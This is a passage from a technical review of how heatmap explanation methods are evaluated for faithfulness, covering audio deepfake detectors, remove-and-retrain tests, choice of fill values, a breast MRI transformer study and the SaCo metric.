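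In a second test, they replaced the frames of loud speech sounds with the average of their neighbours. The EER rose to 17.81%, but at the original threshold the detector accepted only 22.41% of the fakes. Loud speech mattered far more to this detector than silence did when judged by the EER, but the share of accepted fakes suggests the opposite.

An EER-based perturbation test could therefore give a poor score to a heatmap that correctly marks silence. Input Fidelity, which depends on a threshold, can detect such a shift. This supports the idea that one metric can detect what another misses.

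### The scores and the votes

The table gives results for the two datasets with whole-recording labels. Up arrows mark metrics where higher is better, and bold marks the best value for each dataset. All figures are percentages except Input Fidelity, which is a fraction.

| Dataset and metric | GATR | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASVspoof 2019** | | | | |
| Positive area ↑ | 14.56 | **24.22** | 15.44 | 9.89 |
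| Negative area ↓ | **2.22** | 6.72 | 10.64 | 7.14 |
| Average Increase ↑ | **75.29** | 63.21 | 58.89 | 67.54 |
| Average Drop ↓ | **0.35** | 9.43 | 10.57 | 5.68 |
| Average Gain ↑ | 32.09 | **35.15** | 32.79 | 34.18 |
| Input Fidelity ↑ | **0.998** | 0.959 | 0.882 | 0.945 |
| **In-the-Wild** | | | | |
| Positive area ↑ | 25.75 | **42.41** | 39.80 | 32.78 |
| Negative area ↓ | **12.74** | 18.16 | 23.28 | 26.48 |
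| Average Increase ↑ | **65.44** | 60.67 | 58.96 | 60.33 |
| Average Drop ↓ | **21.98** | 26.16 | 26.35 | 29.96 |
| Average Gain ↑ | 43.54 | **47.10** | 47.03 | 44.70 |
| Input Fidelity ↑ | **0.938** | 0.669 | 0.541 | 0.736 |

On both datasets, GATR comes first on four of the six metrics (negative area, Average Increase, Average Drop and Input Fidelity), and GradientSHAP comes first on the other two (positive area and Average Gain). With one vote per metric per dataset, GATR gets eight votes, GradientSHAP gets four, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP get none. Each metric has the same winner on both datasets, even though the detector makes far more errors on In-the-Wild.

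GATR's lead in the negative test is large. If the areas are averages over the range of masking, as their size suggests, replacing GATR's lowest-scored moments in the In-the-Wild recordings raised the EER from 10.8% to an average of only 12.7%, compared with 26.5% for Grad-CAM's. So the moments that GATR ranks lowest seem to matter little to the detector.

GATR does much worse at identifying what the detector needs. On ASVspoof 2019, its positive area of 14.56 is third of the four, well behind GradientSHAP's 24.22. On In-the-Wild, its 25.75 is the lowest, and GradientSHAP's 42.41 is not far from what random scores would give. It also has the lowest Average Gain on both datasets. In the vote, these results count the same as two narrow second places would.

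The vote also counts narrow wins as much as wide ones. GradientSHAP won the vote for Average Gain on In-the-Wild with 47.10% against DeepSHAP's 47.03%. Grinberg and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so it's unclear whether repeating the experiment would give the same winner. The ASVspoof 2019 test set contains 7,355 genuine and 63,882 fake recordings, so the wide gaps are probably not due to which recordings happened to be selected. But DeepSHAP used 20 randomly chosen reference recordings, GradientSHAP used 20 random samples per recording, and the masking noise was also random. The tables don't show how much the results vary with these choices.

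The tables also contain no random or flat heatmap for comparison. Comparing the two orders in the perturbation tests partly makes up for this, because a random ranking should give equal positive and negative areas on average. All four methods have a larger positive area, so they rank the moments better than chance. For Grad-CAM on ASVspoof 2019, the difference is small, at 9.89 against 7.14.

The keep-only scores have no such safeguard. On ASVspoof 2019, GATR's Average Drop of 0.35% and Input Fidelity of 0.998 are almost the same as those of a map of ones. They could come from a heatmap that singles out the right moments or from one that barely changes the recording. GATR's Average Increase of 75.29% rules out a map of ones, but not a nearly flat map like Fake-CAM. Reporting the average score of each method's heatmaps would have helped settle this.

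Sparse heatmaps can have the opposite problem. In their later study of vocoded speech, Grinberg and colleagues found that multiplying a recording's spectrogram by a sparse heatmap distorts the sound enough to affect the detector's decision, so they filled the masked parts with the matching genuine recording. In the January study they multiplied the waveform directly, and setting the negative SHAP scores to zero may have left many gaps in it. Some of GATR's lead over the SHAP methods may therefore come from smoother heatmaps. The later study doesn't settle this because it leaves out GATR. Methods of that family need the transformer's tokens to correspond clearly to positions in the input, and the wrapper that let the other methods score frequencies as well as moments doesn't provide that correspondence.

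### Reading the PartialSpoof results

Grinberg and colleagues used PartialSpoof to check whether the heatmaps give more importance to the fake parts of a recording. They normalised the values in the RCQ rows by dividing each method's RCQs by the one with the largest absolute value.

| Measure | GATR | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCQ, genuine parts | −0.703 | 0.701 | −0.702 | −0.701 |
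| RCQ, fake parts | 1.000 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RMA ↑ | 0.44 | 0.40 | **0.45** | 0.42 |
| RRA ↑ | **0.51** | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

GradientSHAP is the only method that gives the fake parts less than the average score. Grinberg and colleagues cite this result as evidence against GradientSHAP when they discuss its two wins in the other table. DeepSHAP narrowly wins on RMA, which uses the sizes of the scores, and GATR wins on RRA, which uses only their order.

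The large difference in RCQ between GradientSHAP and the other methods shows only that they favour different categories, not how strongly. Since the values for two categories must balance, the smaller category always has the larger RCQ in absolute size. Normalisation turns that value into 1 or −1, and the proportions of fake and genuine sound then fix the other. A heatmap that slightly favoured the fake parts and one that marked only the fake parts would both get 1.000 and about −0.70.

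The ratio does reveal how much of the audio is fake. If the two categories cover all moments, the balance for GATR gives

$$p = \frac{0.703}{1.000 + 0.703} \approx 0.41$$

and the values for the other three methods also give 0.41. This is arithmetic from the table, since Grinberg and colleagues don't state the share. It agrees well with the dataset's own statistics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio*, report that on average 41.97% of each partly fake test recording is synthetic. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* gives 38.46% of all 20-millisecond segments in the test set, including the entirely genuine recordings. Without those recordings, the figure works out at about 43%, and it is slightly too high because a segment counts as fake if any part of it is.

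A flat heatmap would therefore have an RMA of about 0.41 or 0.42. The four methods scored between 0.40 and 0.45, with GradientSHAP just below a flat heatmap, Grad-CAM about level with it, and DeepSHAP and GATR only a few hundredths above it. Dividing the RMAs by the fake share roughly recovers the original RCQs for the fake parts, which would be a few per cent below zero for GradientSHAP and less than 10% above zero for the other methods. In contrast, *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* printed its RCQs without normalising them, so a reader can see that its Grad-CAM scores for one detector were 25.81% above average on fake speech.

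RRA separates the methods more clearly. GATR scored 0.51 and DeepSHAP 0.44, while a flat heatmap with ties broken at random would again score about 0.42. GATR's top-ranked moments are therefore fake somewhat more often than chance, but almost half are still genuine.

GATR's RRA is well above chance, but its RMA is barely above it. This could happen if its relevance scores differ little from one moment to the next, so that a better order barely changes the totals, or if a few very high scores lie in the genuine parts. The first possibility would also help explain GATR's near-perfect keep-only scores on ASVspoof 2019, but Grinberg and colleagues don't report the spread of its relevance scores.

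The developers of PartialSpoof inserted fake segments into genuine recordings and genuine segments into fake ones, using the same speaker each time, so the fake share of a test recording ranges from 0.23% to 99.81%. When a recording is almost entirely fake, nearly any heatmap has an RMA close to 1. Such recordings raise every method's average RMA without helping to distinguish the methods.

Low agreement may also come from the detector instead of the heatmap. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that scores a recording by averaging the scores of its segments, so they could break down its decision without an explanation method. The detector had an EER of 6.19% on whole recordings. When they trained it with labels for whole recordings only and used the segment scores to pick out fake segments, the EER was 40.20%, not far from chance. One of its layers passes information between neighbouring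 segments, so a segment's score may partly reflect its neighbours. Still, a detector can apparently recognise a partly fake recording without concentrating its score on the fake parts, and a faithful heatmap of such a detector would have a low RMA.

If RMA and RRA each count as one vote and the sign of the RCQ counts as a tie between three methods, GATR wins with nine votes over both tables, against four for GradientSHAP and one for DeepSHAP. Grinberg and colleagues don't list the votes this way, and other voting rules can give different results.

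### What GATR's heatmaps suggested about the detector

Grinberg and colleagues then used GATR's heatmaps for whole datasets to test claims from earlier research. One claim, that the artefacts may lie in vowels, came from researchers who had looked at heatmaps for 100 random samples and listened to the recordings.

For genuine recordings, non-speech was the most important category on both ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild. Within speech, the quietest parts mattered most, and Grinberg and colleagues treat these as the beginnings and ends of voiced stretches. For fake recordings, the results conflicted. Quiet speech was the most important category and non-speech the least on ASVspoof 2019, while loud speech was the most important and quiet speech the least on In-the-Wild.

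To compare speech sounds, the researchers transcribed the fake recordings with speech recognition software and aligned the text with the audio. Unstressed vowels were the most important on ASVspoof 2019, followed by consonants. On In-the-Wild, stressed and unstressed vowels were about equally important, and consonants were the least important. The researchers conclude that findings from a few recordings, or even from one large dataset, may not hold elsewhere. They also warn that the detector is easy to attack by changing the background noise or running a denoiser, because it relies on non-speech in genuine recordings, but they didn't try such an attack.

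These conclusions depend on the choice of GATR. Grad-CAM gave speech more importance than non-speech for genuine recordings on ASVspoof 2019, so choosing it would have reversed the main finding.

*How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* offers some outside evidence from another detector trained on ASVspoof 2019. When the heatmap explained the score for "genuine", the RCQ was +38.72% for genuine non-speech and −27.24% for fake speech. When it explained the score for "fake", the corresponding values were −33.43% and +25.81%. These values match the GATR results on ASVspoof 2019, where non-speech supported "genuine" and speech supported "fake". However, they came from applying Grad-CAM, which won no votes in Grinberg and colleagues' comparison, to a later layer of a different network.

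The masking experiment by Staněk and colleagues measures the effect of silence without a heatmap. Altering the silent frames moved almost all the fakes across the threshold, which supports the view that non-speech can strongly affect a detector with an AASIST classifier. The result fits less well with GATR's finding that non-speech was the least important category for fakes on ASVspoof 2019. However, the alteration made the silence resemble that of genuine recordings, so it may have added evidence for "genuine" as well as removing evidence for "fake".

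Staněk and colleagues made the same change to a detector with the same speech network but a different classifier, CA-MHFA. Its EER rose only from 5.26% to 5.32%, and it accepted 5.50% of the fakes at the original threshold. Any finding about silence is therefore specific to the detector, even if the vote picked the right explanation method.

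## Whether the replacement value decides the ranking

Grinberg and colleagues chose noise over silence in response to the main objection to removal tests. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because evidence is missing. The ranking would not change if this strangeness lowered every method's curve by the same amount, so the dispute is over whether it favours some heatmaps over others.

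In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

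### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of the pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
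4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

The new network is trained on images with average-coloured gaps, so the gaps are no longer unusual inputs. If the heatmap is good, removing the pixels it marks as important should remove what any network would need, and accuracy should fall steeply.

On ImageNet and two smaller collections, of food and of birds, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random order, whatever share of the pixels was removed. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than chance. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of 15 heatmaps, each made from a noisy copy of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of such heatmaps.

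ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each. For this reason, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR only on the small images of CIFAR-10.

The more serious objection is that ROAR tests retrained networks, not the network that the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, not of a particular model. Suppose a network recognises the source of a chest X-ray only by its metal side marker, and a faithful heatmap highlights only that marker. If the marker is removed, a retrained network can learn to use something else. In Zech and colleagues' data, most regions of an average image were each enough to identify the source. Accuracy would therefore hardly fall,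 and the faithful heatmap would score poorly.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information. They expect a sharp drop at a later step to reveal the second case. But as the X-ray example shows, that drop may come only after most of the image is gone.

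They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four contain any signal:

$$x_i = d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,(a_i z + \epsilon)$$

Here $x_i$ is feature $i$, and the label depends only on whether the signal $z$ is above zero. The weight $a_i$ is zero for all but the first four features. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features through the weights $d_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a smaller noise term. Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and removed the features in the worst order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and the ones with signal began to be removed. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a bad ranking a good score.

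The formula suggests that the ranking, though wrong about which features predict the label, is partly right about which ones the model uses. The shared noise is roughly ten times as large as the signal, and a model can cancel it by subtracting features that contain only noise from features that contain both. A least-squares model will generally give the 12 features non-zero weights for this purpose, so its output depends on them. ROAR doesn't detect this dependence because a retrained model can cancel the noise with whatever features remain.

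### Filling that is hard to detect

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the network can learn from where pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR cuts a hole on the left of some pictures and on the right of others. The retrained network can get every answer right from the position of the hole. The good heatmap then fails the test because accuracy doesn't fall.

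They describe this leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third can offset the second, but it is zero when the mask is visible in the altered image, which happens when every gap has the same colour.

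To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This may help explain why ROAR ranked some methods below a random baseline. A mask that follows the object's outline reveals a lot about the class, which keeps accuracy up, whereas a random mask reveals nothing about it.

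Their own procedure, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the averaging equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

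Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 in several ways and computed the rank correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative perturbation, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Positive and negative perturbation, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
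| With and without retraining, positive perturbation | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, negative perturbation | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, a method's rank in the positive test did not predict its rank in the negative test. For example, of the four methods based on Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came first in the negative test and last in the positive one. With ROAD's filling, it came first in both. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the ranking, so ROAD omits it, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

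These figures are the best evidence that the fill can decide a ranking. They don't show that the new ranking is correct, because two tests with the same bias would also agree. The leak also can't fully explain the lack of agreement when the network isn't retrained, because the original network was never trained on masked images.

A less conspicuous fill may also remove less evidence. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring segments of an image and found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than using one colour for all of them. The difference grew as the segments got smaller. Similarly, if ROAD reconstructs a removed pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours, the network loses almost nothing, however important the pixel was.

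### The advantage of compact heatmaps

ROAD can reconstruct scattered missing pixels more easily than a solid block. Removing the pixels that a heatmap scores highest may therefore lower the network's accuracy more when they are clustered than when they are spread out, even if both heatmaps are equally faithful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that ROAR has this bias too. They compared two removal orders that contain no information about the network, one using random pixels and the other a random rectangle. When they removed half of each image in a dataset of birds, a retrained network classified 70.99% of the images correctly after random pixels were removed and 28.15% after a rectangle was removed.

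They then blurred the heatmaps from several methods before running the tests. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had earlier suggested that smooth maps may have an advantage in ROAR, and reported that its own method's maps matched the top-scoring methods after smoothing.

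Song and colleagues also give a small example of how a heatmap can score well without describing the model. An input has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. A heatmap that always ranks the first pixel higher gets the best possible ROAR score, because no retrained network can predict the label from the second pixel. The heatmap would get this score for any model, including one that uses only the second pixel.

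The blurring experiment is weaker evidence than the rectangle because some of the blurred heatmaps may really have been better guides to the important regions. Averaging a noisy measurement with its neighbours can bring it closer to the truth without adding information. This can't explain the random rectangle's result. That result also suggests another explanation for the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

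### Training the network to expect gaps

ROAR trains a new network for every heatmap method. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) instead trains one network that can handle gaps in images, then uses it both to make the heatmaps and to test them. This avoids the objection that ROAR tests the wrong network. Brocki and Chung set random pixels and small random squares to zero in about half of the training batches. These gaps don't depend on any heatmap, so their shape can't reveal the class.

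The extra training slightly reduced accuracy, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, a dataset of food photographs. It affected the ranking of methods much more. The table gives the area between the negative and positive perturbation curves on Food101, where higher is better. "Signed" heatmaps distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, while "unsigned" ones show only the strength of the influence.

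| Method | Ordinary training | Training with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad (unsigned) | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| SmoothGrad × input (signed) | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients (unsigned) | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Integrated Gradients (signed) | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient × input (signed) | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Random order | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Signed Integrated Gradients was one of the worst methods on the ordinary network and one of the best on the network trained with gaps. The difference comes from the negative test, which removes the evidence against the class first. At the start of this test, the class score rose on the network trained with gaps, as it should, but fell immediately on the ordinary network. Brocki and Chung suggest that the disturbance from the gaps outweighed the benefit of removing the contrary evidence on the ordinary network.

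This fits the idea that artefacts can change a ranking, but the two columns describe different networks. The new training may also have changed what the network relies on, or made its gradients more informative. A researcher who has to explain a finished model can't use this procedure without changing the model.

Two other procedures take the same approach. IDSDS, the in-domain single-deletion score, trains a network on images with missing patches, then removes only one patch at a time during the test. F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and limits how much the test removes. Fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch, but the copy may still differ from the original model.

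### Letting a transformer skip the patches

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so something must fill the gap. A transformer can leave a patch out. In each layer, token $i$ combines information from the other tokens with weights

$$A_{ij} = \frac{m_j \exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k m_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the raw attention score. Normally every $m_j$ is 1. Attention masking sets it to 0 for the removed patches, so that the remaining tokens receive nothing from them and the other weights still add up to 1.

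Removing the masked patches from the input avoids choosing a colour and requires no retraining. But it works only on transformers, and a network that has always received complete images may still respond oddly when given only a few patches. The positions of the remaining patches also reveal the shape of the mask.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study, compared attention masking with three fills in September 2026. Its dataset contains 1,022 scans of single breasts, 116 of them in the test set, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The model uses one vision transformer to process each slice of a scan and a second transformer to combine the slices. The study tested seven explanation methods, but it tested only the five class-specific methods with all four replacements.

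Brightness values were scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "Black" was −10 and "white" was +10, both outside the range of the test scans. The third fill was the lowest brightness in each scan. The study removed patches in steps of 5%, from the most important to the least, and computed the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
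|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.342 | 0.327 | **0.336** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.332** | **0.323** | **0.336** |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention with gradients in different ways, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. The two versions of GMAR have the same scores here.

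With black patches, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so none was clearly better than a random order, which scored 0.355. With attention masking, the best two scored 0.336, far better than the random order's 0.512. Black patches seem to make the network's confidence drop to about one third, the average it would give the three classes if it ignored its input. All the areas for black patches are close to that value. If confidence dropped this far after the first few patches, the order of the rest could hardly affect the area.

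In the table, changing the replacement only reorders methods with close scores, which is weaker support than the study needs for its conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout always take the first two places. Their order with the black fill is reversed with the other two fills, and they tie with attention masking, but the gap between them is never more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap. Grad-SAM and GMAR also swap places, with a gap of at most 0.004. HiResCAM is always last of the five.

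The study gives GMAR's area with attention masking as 0.412 in this comparison but as 0.445 or 0.447, depending on the version, in another. Either of the higher values would put GMAR last, behind HiResCAM.

The gap between the random order and the best method changed most. It was 0.009 for black, 0.077 for white, 0.153 for the lowest brightness and 0.176 for attention masking. So an ordinary fill separated the methods from chance almost as well as attention masking did, as long as its value occurred in the scan. The black fill was ten standard deviations below the mean, much more extreme than black in a photograph, so its failure doesn't necessarily apply to tests on photographs.

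The study prefers attention masking as the most principled option and treats the wider separation as a sign of reliability. Wide separation is useful, but a biased test could also produce it, as the random rectangle did for ROAR.

The other two methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, don't depend on the class, and the study tested them only with attention masking. They scored 0.407 and 0.413. For a fairer comparison, the study averaged the heatmaps of the class-specific methods over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, well behind both. Averaging over the classes therefore moved Grad-CAM much further down the ranking than any change of fill did.

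The model was right on only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a heatmap can be faithful to a poor model, but according to the study, the ranking may not hold for stronger models. The 116 scans were also too few to determine the order of the top methods, whose scores were close.

### Removal in sound

In audio, the obvious replacement is silence, which also occurs naturally. But silence can itself be evidence. When Staněk and colleagues altered the silent frames, their detector accepted almost all the fakes. Noise adds energy that wasn't there. Removing a band of frequencies is also a problem, because ordinary recordings rarely have an empty band in the middle of the spectrum.

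In January 2026, Buck, Cosma and colleagues used such bands in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* to test heatmaps for a model that detects machine faults from sound. They divided the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into five equal bands, set one band at a time to zero in the spectrogram and recorded how much the model's output changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and each band's average heatmap score.

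The average correlation across 14 types of machine was 0.884 for Occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for Integrated Gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad. Occlusion makes its heatmaps by covering small areas of the spectrogram and recording the change in output. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it an advantage, since the test does nearly the same thing with larger areas. Grad-CAM's correlation ranged from 0.922 for a toy car to −0.253 for a toy train.

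The out-of-distribution problem is especially severe here because the model's output measures how far a recording lies from normal recordings. An empty band could change the output simply because normal recordings don't have one. The lowest band usually contains the most energy, so emptying it alters the recording the most. A heatmap that only tracked loudness might therefore do well.

It is also unclear how much retraining reduced this problem. Buck and colleagues say in their overview that they retrain the model after removing each band, but their formula for the correlations only compares the outputs for the original and altered recordings. Some of the significance values are also hard to reconcile with the correlations. For band saws, a correlation of 0.090 counts as significant, but one of 0.640 does not. The study provides stronger evidence that the heatmaps disagree about frequency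 than it does for its ranking of the methods.

### The case for simple fills

The definition of relevance that led Samek and colleagues to use random colours in 2015 is also a reply to the objection. In symbols, the relevance of region $r$ is the average drop

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x) - f(x_{r \leftarrow u})\big]$$

where $x_{r \leftarrow u}$ is the image with random values $u$ in place of the region. On this definition, the drop can't be an artefact, because sensitivity to random replacement is what relevance means.

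This makes the test consistent, but the measured faithfulness then depends on the fill. A heatmap that correctly predicts the effect of coloured noise may be wrong about the effect of replacing a dog with grass, and people who look at heatmaps usually want to know about the second kind of change. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a later review that Samek co-wrote, uses a different fill. To avoid visual artefacts, it fills the gaps by inpainting, which estimates the missing pixels from the rest of the image.

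Another defence is to keep a simple fill but compare both removal orders. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) do this in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. If the strangeness of an altered image lowers its score by an amount that depends only on how much of the image is missing, both curves fall equally at each step and the area between them stays the same. Comparing both orders therefore makes the size of the result more meaningful, but it doesn't affect the ranking, because such a loss would be the same for every method in a single order too.

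Comparing the two tests is more useful if the loss in score depends on the edges between original and filled regions. Removing the top 30% of a ranking creates the same edges as keeping only the top 30%, which is what remains after the negative test removes the other 70%. Over the full range, both tests therefore produce the same edges in total. A scattered heatmap loses more score to these edges than a compact one, but the loss is the same in both tests, so subtracting one area under the curve from the other cancels it.

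This cancellation works only if the strangeness of the altered images lowers the score by a fixed amount. It fails if the fill overwhelms the network, as black seems to have done on the breast scans, because both curves then drop to the same low level and almost no difference remains between them. It also fails if the test stops halfway, or if the disturbance depends on which pixels are missing and not just on the edges. Brocki and Chung's results suggest such a case, because training the network on images with gaps reversed the order of several methods even though they used the area between the two curves.

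Defenders can also point to tests in which the order didn't change. Møller and colleagues computed the insertion area minus the deletion area for three methods on a ConvNeXt network, with three different fills:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column. But Ra-NEM was trained on all three replacement values, so it was likely to lead whichever one the test used. Only the comparison between RISE and Integrated Gradients is informative, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur.

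### When the order changes

The replacement value sometimes decides the ranking. Rong and colleagues found the largest changes among methods that score individual pixels and produce scattered maps, where a slight difference in shape affects how much a fill hides. In the breast MRI study, which used whole patches, only methods with nearly equal scores swapped places. A large lead that holds with several fills is therefore unlikely to depend on the replacement value, but a narrow lead measured with one fill might.

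None of the remedies provides a neutral fill. ROAR makes the filled images familiar to the network by retraining, so it no longer tests the original network. ROAD may leave some of the evidence in place, training with gaps changes the model, and attention masking works only for transformers. For a finished model, the simplest precaution is to repeat the test with two or three fills whose values occur in real inputs, and to include a random order each time. If no method beats the random order, as with the black patches, the fill is unsuitable and the ranking is uninformative.

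Grinberg and colleagues used only noise as the replacement, so the effect of the replacement value on their perturbation results is unknown. GATR's wide lead in the negative test on In-the-Wild may well hold if silence or background sound is used instead. DeepSHAP's lead over GATR in the positive test on ASVspoof 2019 is narrow enough that a different replacement could reverse it.

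## Whether a better area means a more faithful heatmap

Even a perfect fill for the removed pixels would not show whether the area under a perturbation curve measures faithfulness well. The area uses only the order of a heatmap's scores, and it reflects the network's output without checking the computation that produced it.

### What the order leaves out

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, changed the spread of the scores in a Score-CAM heatmap. The heatmap looked more sharply focused, but its areas under the curves stayed the same. To capture the difference, they proposed Deletion Correlation, the linear correlation between each part's score and the fall in output when the test removes that part. Insertion Correlation does the same for the rises during insertion. On photographs of birds, five explanation methods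 had deletion correlations between 0.32 and 0.57, but their insertion correlations were all slightly below zero. A part's score was therefore almost no help in predicting its effect in the insertion test. Gomez and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the methods, because nobody had designed them to produce such a correlation.

SaCo, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, also uses the size of the scores. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, sort the pixels by score and divide them into equal groups, usually ten. They replace one group at a time with the image's average value, restoring it before they replace the next. Then they compare every pair of groups:

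$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is the total score of the $i$-th highest-scoring group, and $d_i$ is the drop in the model's confidence when only that group is removed. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and random heatmaps should average 0.

The earlier four-region model shows how the measures differ. Its regions A, B, C and D contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and each forms its own group.

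| Heatmap | A | B | C | D | Deletion area (lower is better) | SaCo | Deletion Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the contributions | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.325 | 1 | 1 |
| Same order, steeper | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.325 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Wrong order, nearly flat | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0 | −0.14 |

The steep heatmap badly understates region B, but its SaCo is still perfect. SaCo uses the sizes of the scores only to decide how much each mistake counts, so any heatmap that puts the groups in the right order gets a 1. But Deletion Correlation gives the first two heatmaps different scores.

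SaCo's main advantage is its clear zero point. Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on three vision transformers. Random heatmaps sometimes beat established methods on the usual removal measures, including ATTCAT and Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, but the random heatmaps' SaCo scores stayed near zero. One example image suggests why the removal measures struggled. The network lost more than 0.9 of its confidence once the top 30% of pixels were removed, whichever of three heatmaps ranked them, including a random one, so their curves could hardly differ after that point.

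Removing one group at a time fails, though, when regions are redundant. In the photograph where either the ear or the tail is enough for "cat", removing any single region changes nothing, so all the drops are zero. Since SaCo counts ties as correct, every heatmap with unequal scores then gets a perfect 1. The number of groups also affects how methods rank. ATTCAT rose from sixth of the ten methods with five groups to second with twenty. SaCo's rankings of individual images correlated only weakly with those of four removal measures, at 0.18 to 0.22, which shows that it measures something different but not that it is better.

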